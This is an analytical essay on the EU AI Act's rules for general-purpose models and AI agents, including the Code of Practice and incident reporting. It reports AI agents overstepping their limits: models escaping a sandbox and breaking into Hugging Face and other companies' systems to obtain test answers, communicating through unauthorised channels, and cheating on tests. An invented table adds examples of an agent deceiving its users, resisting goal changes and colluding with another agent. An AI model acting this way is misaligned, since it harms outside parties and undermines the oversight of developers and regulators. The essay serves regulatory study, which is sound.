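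Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

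A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission wants them to estimate whether they will reach the threshold before the main training run starts. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid these duties by pointing to its safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. Excluding certain uses in the terms of service, as the maker of the office agent did, would not help either.

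### What their providers must do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it fail. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

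In the Commission's view, the duty to assess and reduce risk applies throughout the model's life, from the start of the main pre-training run through everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. This suits trained systems, whose behaviour can change at any stage. ChatGPT's goblins, for example, came from a round of training after the one that taught the model language.

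The Act is less clear about a provider's duties for a model it never releases. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps its developer with research may not meet either condition.

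### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not explain how to carry out these duties, but a code of practice does. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The part on systemic risk is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit risks. It must then identify the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure or privacy, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

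Next it analyses the risks. It gathers outside evidence such as incident records, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate". The tests must include open-ended ones that look for "unexpected behaviours". The testers must try to prevent the model from deceiving them and must give it tools like those it will probably have in use. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too.

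The company compares the results with acceptance criteria in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these are measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The company must add a safety margin for errors in its assessment and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

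The safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring its outputs and limiting who has access. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by the model itself.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, in which it explains why it judges the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It must update the report if it has reason to doubt the judgement, and generally every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

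The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. To be sure of complying, a large company should have a senior manager who monitors that risk and does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on these rules because they need clarification more than the Code's other measures on responsibility.

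### Where the Code covers unspecified behaviour

In the Code, loss of control means people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without anyone misusing the model. The Code also lists "propensities", or tendencies, that providers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Several describe behaviour that a law based on intended purpose can miss. The examples in the table are invented.

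| Tendency | Meaning | Example in a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | The model does something other than what people wanted | It rejects applications unread to finish by Friday |
| Deception | The model systematically produces false beliefs in others, for instance by hiding its abilities in a test | It regularly reports reading applications that it never opened |
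| Lawlessness | The model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have | It keeps applicants' data that the hotel must delete |
| Harmful resistance to goal modification | The model resists attempts to change its goal | It continues to use the old selection criteria after the manager changes them |
| Collusion | The model works with other AI systems in harmful ways | It and a scheduling agent conceal each other's missed deadlines |

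The same idea appears in Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital creates no duty of its own, but this one makes it hard to argue that lawmakers were thinking only of people who misuse AI.

However, none of these tendencies is illegal in itself. The provider has to consider whether they could cause systemic harm. Leaving 60 applications unread at one hotel is far too small a harm to count, but the same shortcut in thousands of recruitment tools might. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models skip work too. A provider could conclude, with some justification, that it is not responsible for dealing with unread job applications.

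### Does the provider still have to foresee the harm?

Faroldi's objection to risk assessment also applies here, at least in part. Systemic risk covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and someone has to write the scenarios that the Code requires, so a danger that nobody at the company thinks of could go unexamined.

But the provider has less to foresee than under Article 9. It can test whether a model lies about its work or evades oversight without knowing whether the customer runs a hotel or a hospital. Removing such a tendency may benefit every product built on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that a model's developer can limit the reproduction of sensitive training data more reliably than each company that builds an agent. The open-ended tests and the safety margin also offer some protection against dangers missing from the provider's scenarios.

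A model's tendencies vary with its surroundings, which weakens this approach. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and Anthropic's safety training for a chatbot did not cover an agent with access to email. Under the Code, providers address this by testing the model with the tools and software it is likely to have, based on their plans and on products that already use similar models. This should work for an ordinary coding agent, but it helps less with a kind of product that nobody has built yet.

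### Are the safeguards suited to long tasks?

A filter that checks a chatbot's answers can block instructions for making a nerve agent because the danger is visible in the text. It would have more trouble with an AI agent that frees up storage by listing the files, sorting them by size and deleting the largest, because these are all normal commands. The deletion is harmful only because another team needs the file, and the filter may not have that information.

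Many of the Code's examples of safeguards, such as filtering outputs and training a model to refuse requests, suit single answers better than long tasks. One example does concern agents, and includes ways to identify them, protocols for communication between them, and tools to monitor incidents. These could help someone find out which agent deleted the file, but they would not necessarily have prevented the deletion.

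The evaluation rules are better suited to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues read the requirement for open-ended testing as covering how a model behaves when it uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. A provider might therefore discover in testing that its model deletes files carelessly and train it to ask first.

More direct protections, such as requiring approval before a deletion, belong in the agent's software. The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models, not of systems, although model providers must take the surrounding software into account as far as they can foresee it. If another company builds the agent, the model's provider can recommend an approval step but may not be able to enforce it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

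### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under the Code, as under Article 9, the provider decides how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers have to set their criteria in advance. This makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a model fails to meet them just before launch. The company can still revise its framework, but the Code requires it to record how and why, and to give the AI Office the new version.

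The AI Office can question a generous limit only if it has good information, and most of that information comes from the provider. The report on a model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of a large number of runs. The probability that five random samples contain at least one such run is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

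The AI Office would therefore see no misbehaviour in about 95% of such reports. It would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It can ask for more samples, and the provider must also include any run important for understanding a risk. But the provider decides which runs are important, and the AI Office needs staff who can examine them.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a recent open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. This demand is sensible, because independent evaluators do not fully solve the problem. A provider can go ahead without them if it searches for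 qualified ones and finds none, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

### Who has signed?

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the safety chapter.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it holds back innovation and that Europe was on "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still missing from the list in September 2026.

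The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has the duties in Article 55. If it follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Such a company can be harder for outsiders to scrutinise. They can compare a signatory's conduct with the published Code, but they may not know what a non-signatory such as Meta has told the Commission.

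### Models below the threshold

Article 55 normally doesn't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, even if the model powers an agent with access to a hospital's records. The Commission itself calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capabilities. It can bring smaller models under the article by designating them, but only if their capabilities or impact are comparable to the leading models', and a mediocre model can also do damage if it has too much access.

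The threshold may also cover too many models. The Code's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures of capability.

The rules also leave a gap when a company retrains someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently do this much retraining.

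Behaviour can change with much less training. Kutasov and colleagues needed only about 10,000 training responses to make Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct in tests much rarer. A company that chose its examples badly could presumably make a model worse with as little training. The company would not become the model's provider, so it would have no duty under Article 55 to check. The original provider's safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them by retraining, but that provider may never learn what an ordinary customer has done.

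### When another company builds the agent

Suppose the maker of the recruitment agent pays to use another company's model. From December 2027, the agent's maker must meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's developer has its own duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The table shows who must assess risks under the Act in each combination.

| | The agent is high-risk | The agent is not high-risk |
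|---|---|---|
| The model has systemic risk | The agent's provider assesses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the model's provider assesses systemic risks | Only the model's provider must assess risks, and only systemic ones |
| The model does not have systemic risk | Only the agent's provider must assess risks | Neither provider must assess risks |

The agent's maker needs to know the model's weaknesses. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the model's provider must give the maker enough information to comply with the Act and to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the provider knows that its model often reports unfinished work as finished, the agent's maker probably can't assess the risks without being told.

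But the provider may protect trade secrets, and the Act does not entitle the agent's maker to the full report the provider sends to the AI Office. Under the Code, the provider publishes a summary of that report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. With enough bargaining power, the agent's maker could obtain more information through the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers.

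The duty to inform does not cover free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission reasons that such models are already transparent, because anyone can download the weights and read about the design. But nobody can tell from the weights that an agent will skip applications when time is short, so the maker of the recruitment agent would have to find this out by testing.

Even a willing model provider cannot supply all the information other companies need. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only after a company has combined a model with particular tools in a particular setting. Information therefore also has to flow back to the model's provider. The Code requires signatories to make it easier for other companies to report serious incidents. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that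 the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models.

A model's provider can also avoid responsibility by clearly forbidding the use of its model in the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product for EU customers anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm selling recruitment software could then have to meet the four duties in Article 55 for a model it did not train, if the model has systemic risk. The firm could test how the model behaves, but it might have no access to the training records or the weights, and no way to correct any problems it found.

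## Did the EU rules reach the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the best-documented cases, the developers were still testing the models, and no customer was involved. The break-ins are therefore a better test of the EU's rules for models than of its rules for uses.

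### What the models did

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, report that OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test, apparently without anyone having told them to.

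Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a summary of the company's investigation, attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of comparable scale, also took part. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

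OpenAI had foreseen some of the danger. It wanted the models to find security flaws, and it used a sandbox because that skill is dangerous. METR had also reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. But Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape and carry out a multistep attack. The company knew about this general kind of failure but underestimated how severe it could be.

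In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers believe the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. In another case, its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

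Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model on a cybersecurity test found information online, guessed login details and entered the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

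### Why no risk tier applied

The duties for high-risk systems had not started in July, but they would not have applied anyway. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, marking exams and running power stations. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, which is not a listed use.

Selling the same agents would probably not have changed this. A security firm might buy them to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks. That is an ordinary commercial service, but Annex III doesn't list it either. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

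The tiers also depend on the victim being someone a system was used on, such as a job applicant or a pupil. A regulator can then start from the use and work out who needs protection. But Hugging Face had not bought OpenAI's agents, and nobody had planned to use them on it. The agents broke in because the answers were there.

Adding cybersecurity tests to the list of regulated uses would help only with agents assigned those tests. An agent with the same skills and internet access might break into a system while looking for a shortcut in some other task. Use-based rules therefore cannot cover harm to outsiders that depends more on an agent's abilities and access than on its assigned task. They can still be useful for hiring software, and lawmakers had written the separate rules for models partly because regulating uses was not enough.

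### Was the model on the market?

The duties on providers of models with systemic risk apply only if the provider has placed the model on the EU market. This condition is easier to assess for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the duties applied to OpenAI even during a test. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU.

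It is harder to say whether the rules covered the internal model, which played the largest part. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research some months before the break-ins, gives arguments for and against the Act covering internally deployed models.

The argument against applying the Act starts with Article 2(1), which covers providers that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service. "Putting into service" expressly includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, the article lists only placing on the market, even though lawmakers had a phrase that covered in-house use. Recital 97 adds that the duties start once a model is on the market. The Act's exclusion of research models and prototypes also supports the reading that it does not cover models used only in-house.

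One reply is that "placing on the market" can cover internal use. The term requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but Pistillo points out that this need not mean a sale, and that a 2023 EU regulation defines that phrase to include use in a company's own business. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, listed by Freshfields, also include some internal use. But Pistillo doubts that this broad reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and notes that it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

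Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. It has three steps:

1. A model on its own can do little. To write software or run experiments, it needs tools and access to computers, and connecting it to these makes it part of an AI system.
2. When a company's staff in the EU start using that system for its intended purpose, the company has arguably put it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

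Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the odd result that the Act covers in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The argument relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The recital also contains the exception for internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

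If the agents had exposed personal data about people in the EU, the break-in would have affected those people's rights, and the company might have lost that exception as a result. It would then have learned, too late to prevent the accident, that it should have assessed the risks of a model it had reason to consider exempt.

Andrš (2026) returned to the question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, after OpenAI stated in its technical report that the internal model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident. Andrš argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. Andrš considers this especially important for AI systems that develop their own successors, because companies often use such systems internally.

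"May" seems to be the right word. Pistillo's argument is strong for a model that staff in Europe already use every day, but much weaker for one that a few researchers in another country have only tested. OpenAI's summary does not make clear which of these its research model more closely resembles.

### Does the exemption for testing apply?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so OpenAI seems to have a good defence. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act's scope for this reason.

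Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only activity before any deployment, including an internal one. On that reading, if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for ordinary work, the exemption would not cover a later test. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on the same facts as whether the model was on the market.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI's test probably did not become that kind of testing when the models reached another company's servers. Real-world testing is a trial that a provider plans, and OpenAI had planned a test with no connection to the outside world.

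Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, but calling something a "research model" does not prove that it qualifies. Pistillo interprets the exemption narrowly, by comparison with the EU's chemicals law. That law treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it has a different category for research aimed at products. On this reading, the AI exemption could cover a model that researchers train to study how deception arises, but it would not cover one that helps a company build its next commercial model.

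Pistillo acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. Some scientific projects, such as the particle accelerator at CERN, are enormous, and a discovery about how networks learn can end up in a product. But an internal model that does both kinds of research would fail the "sole purpose" test, and a company's most capable model is likely to do both.

The table assumes that the model has systemic risk.

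| The model's status at the time of the break-in | Do the duties in Article 55 apply? |
|---|---|
| The provider already offered it in the EU | Yes, including during later tests |
| Staff in the EU already used it for ordinary work | Yes on Pistillo's reading, but this is disputed |
| The provider built and used it only for scientific research | No |
| The provider was only testing it, but releases it in the EU later | Yes from its release, and the provider must also have dealt with risks during development |
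| The provider was only testing it, and never releases it | Probably not |

The Commission takes the view that the duties cover a model's whole life. This is compatible with Article 2(8) if the model eventually reaches the market, but nothing clearly triggers the duties if it never does.

A weakness in the model rules is that a developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house may have fewer obligations to the EU than one that sells a safer model to the public. Keeping a model in-house protects people from its misuse, but it does not protect an outside company if the model escapes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. Gori attributes the difficulty to the Act's origin in product law, which is built around when a product enters the market.

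### Was it a serious incident?

Even if the Act applied to the model, OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was a "serious incident". Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty under Article 73 to report to national authorities.

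Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), for AI systems. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, it covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
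- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent is a system built on a model, so the definition can still be applied to a model's provider. But only some of the listed harms fit a break-in. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and although many developers depend on the platform, it would be hard to argue that the disruption was irreversible. Having to rebuild compromised systems could count as serious harm to a company's property, and unauthorised access to personal data could breach data protection law. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, so a provider could dispute both points.

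The Code of Practice requires its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and generally gives them five days to make the first report. A company that has not signed could still insist on the narrower wording of Article 3(49).

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that its wording may not require reports of future incidents. One of the models involved in the July attack was Sol, and the attack did enough damage that it could be called serious. In a future incident, an internal model might act alone, enter a company's server and leave without copying anything. The developer could then argue that the model was never on the market and that none of the listed harms occurred. People trying to prevent the next attack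 could still learn almost as much from such an escape as from a damaging one.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems case or the one involving the German-language website, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. A narrow interpretation could be correct if OpenAI's agents only fetched public information in the RubyGems case, as the company says, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. That interpretation is harder to defend if the independent researchers are right. The problem is that the company decides whether an incident is serious before the AI Office has seen the evidence.

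The definition also fits poorly when several agents contribute to a failure. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for concentrating on single failures by single agents, where one cause leads to one harm. At Hugging Face, several models worked together. A provider that examined each agent's actions separately might find only minor faults and no serious incident.

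US state laws would have required even less. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face case arguably did not qualify. By comparison, the EU's rules did fairly well, since a regulator received a report about the most serious case.

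### What the regulators did

The AI Office's enforcement powers started on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

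OpenAI already had its duties when the main break-in happened in July, but the Commission could not fine model providers for neglecting them until slightly later. The Commission can still ask about the break-in, and the Act allows fines for companies that refuse to answer a formal request or give misleading information.

In early September, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for them to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A week later, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report on RubyGems.

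By then, the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

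On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This is some evidence that the new powers matter, because the companies can no longer decide how much to disclose.

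The latest known step came in November, when Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Later that month, civil society groups were still urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. It had not announced any such measure over the break-ins.

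Four months is not long for such an investigation, so the lack of a fine proves little. The size of the team is more worrying. According to Stan, the unit that has to use the new powers has 36 people. If only 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, the unit has roughly two to seven people per company. Those people also have to read reports, run evaluations and deal with emergencies. The developers have far more staff and know their own models better.

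Independent researchers, not the AI Office, made the RubyGems case public four months after it happened. A larger unit might check companies' answers more thoroughly, but it could not watch every computer that an escaped agent might reach, so it would still depend on someone noticing an incident that the developer had not reported.

### Are the Commission's powers enough?

The European Commission thinks the EU rules did reach the agents. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

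This is largely convincing for a model on sale in Europe. The AI Office can examine the model, require its provider to reduce the risks and, as a last resort, take it off the market. A provider that wants to keep its European customers has a strong reason to cooperate.

These measures are much less useful against a model that nobody can buy. The Commission cannot recall the model, because no customers have it. Banning its sale in Europe would not stop a laboratory in California from testing it, or stop an escaped agent from reaching a server in Paris. The Commission could still put pressure on the developer through the models the developer does sell, but it would need legal grounds connected to those models.

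Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but says a provider can respond that it has fixed the problem or has shut down the model and switched to another. If the cause was a badly isolated test environment, the next model could escape in the same way.

Pandit suggests examining whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. Pandit also thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such limits would be more useful than a recall for an incident like the one in July. But OpenAI had already tried to keep its models off the internet, so the AI Office would have to test whether any restriction it ordered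 worked.

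## What is the case for regulating uses all the same?

The case for regulating uses is strong for applicants, pupils, patients and borrowers, because such rules protect them when someone uses AI to make a decision about them. Far more people are in that position than will ever have an agent break into their servers. Rules about hiring and exam marking did not protect Hugging Face, but nobody wrote them to stop escaped agents.

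### Harm depends on the setting

Older AI systems, whether they scored loan applicants, tenants or job candidates, all helped someone make a decision about a person, so lawmakers could write one set of rules on fairness and explanation for all of them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models have no such shared function. The same model may write unsuitable children's stories, invent facts or expose a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents, and leave security holes when it writes programs.

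To write a single rule for the model, a regulator has to ignore these differences. According to Wang and colleagues, that leaves mostly technical properties to base the rule on, such as the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it, and these are often poor guides to harm. They call the resulting rules broad but shallow.

The same problem affects testing. An evaluator of loan software can hold back past cases with known outcomes and test its predictions against them, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Nobody has known outcomes for everything a general model might do, so evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, which are often only loosely related to how well the model does a real job. Customers then change the model's behaviour with their own prompts and training. Vaid's experiments support this, since the same models cheated far more often when working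 with a teammate that cheated.

But general models have more in common than their size, because very different users want some of the same behaviour from them. A hospital, a bank and a publisher of children's stories all want a model that reports its own work truthfully and doesn't break out of a test environment. Testers can compare models on such behaviour, as Gray Swan did for cheating.

As an exception, Wang and colleagues would regulate the technology directly if rules on uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One of their examples is catastrophic harm, including loss of control over advanced AI, because a remedy afterwards may come too late. Their paper defends use-based rules well for ordinary harms, but it offers little support for relying on them alone.

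### Duties about results

EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The law does not require intent, so if the recruitment agent favours men because of a pattern it learned in training, the hotel can't defend itself by showing that nobody programmed or could have predicted the pattern.

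For unspecified behaviour, the best argument for regulating uses is that a duty about results applies however the behaviour arose. Article 9 of the AI Act, by contrast, covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable. The Act contains few duties about results. Its requirements for high-risk systems mainly concern what providers do, such as assessing risks, testing and designing systems that keep logs. A provider could do all of this carefully and still sell an agent that discriminates. The Act can support equality law, though, because the logs might give a rejected applicant the evidence for a claim.

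Without that evidence, the applicant may never suspect anything. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the agent chooses 15 men and 5 women. If sex made no difference, five or fewer women would be chosen only about 2% of the time. The result is suspicious, but a rejected woman can't see it because she knows only that she was rejected.

For this to work, lawmakers must also have already prohibited the result. The agent that left 60 applications unread may have skipped the last ones to arrive. If late applicants did not differ from the others in sex, age or ethnic origin, equality law would probably not help them, however unfair their treatment was.

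### Regulators who know the field

A medical regulator knows that missing a heart attack is worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. A general AI authority would have to learn this, as well as which errors are worse in banks, schools and lifts. Wang and colleagues point out that each legal field has built up its own tests and experts over decades, and that a single AI policy could overlook the people best placed to help.

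The EU is moving partly towards sector law. Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that companies need not follow both sets of rules. A separate proposal from December 2025 would regulate medical devices that use AI mainly under medical device law, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

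However, a heart specialist may know little about how models generalise, and one model can bring the same fault into many sectors. If a model tends to skip the end of long documents, a medical regulator may see a missed allergy, a bank supervisor may see a bad loan, and a labour inspector may see an unread job application, and each could reasonably treat the problem as an isolated mistake.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, propose a system for sharing incident reports across sectors in a standard format. This would help a great deal, but they rely on industry to develop it, and companies may be unwilling to share their most embarrassing incidents. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project.

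### Rules that outlast techniques

Rules about a technique encourage companies to switch techniques. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had similar commercial advantages and possibly equal or greater risks, yet complied with the letter of the law.

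The computing threshold for general-purpose models could have the same weakness. Meyers and colleagues warn that it may quickly become a poor measure of risk as developers get better at distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and at building small, specialised models. A rule against discriminatory hiring, by contrast, applies to an employer whatever the size of the model it uses.

But lists of uses become outdated too, as the arrival of ChatGPT showed. Equality law has lasted better because it prohibits a result, whatever tool causes it.

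Neutrality between techniques also has a drawback. A hand-written exam scorer and a trained one may be equally accurate on average, but an inspector can read the rules only in the hand-written one. A law that treats the two identically doesn't account for this difference, which is what makes trained systems hard to regulate.

### Does the AI Act follow its own principle?

Someone can accept all these arguments and still think the AI Act is a poor example of risk-based law. They might support regulating by risk because it lets authorities focus their limited time on the most dangerous uses, but think the Act departs from that principle in several ways.

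The AI Act concentrates on risks and gives little weight to benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer justify a risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it, so a scanner that nobody can fully explain may be acceptable if it finds more tumours. The AI Act has no equally clear rule.

The EU AI Act also relies on a fixed list rather than assessing the evidence about each system. A harmless tool for finding duplicate files may need an exemption because of its sector, while a health app that is not legally a medical device may avoid the high-risk duties altogether. Gerlach's *The case of the EU AI Act* raised a similar objection while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It cited a survey in which 33–50% of European start-ups thought their technology might be high-risk, far above the Commission's estimate of 5–15% of applications.

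The rules for general-purpose models depart furthest from the principle. The probability and severity of harm depend heavily on what people do with a model, and the amount of computation used to train it measures neither. A supporter of risk-based law need not call for the repeal of these rules, because the Commission can revise the threshold and add better indicators.

The criticism of the threshold is fair, but it would be a much weaker argument against having any rules for models. Those were the only rules in the Act that could plausibly have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If trained systems are less predictable than hand-written ones, a law that regulates in proportion to risk has to consider how engineers built a system as well as what it is for.

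### A triage system with a hidden bias

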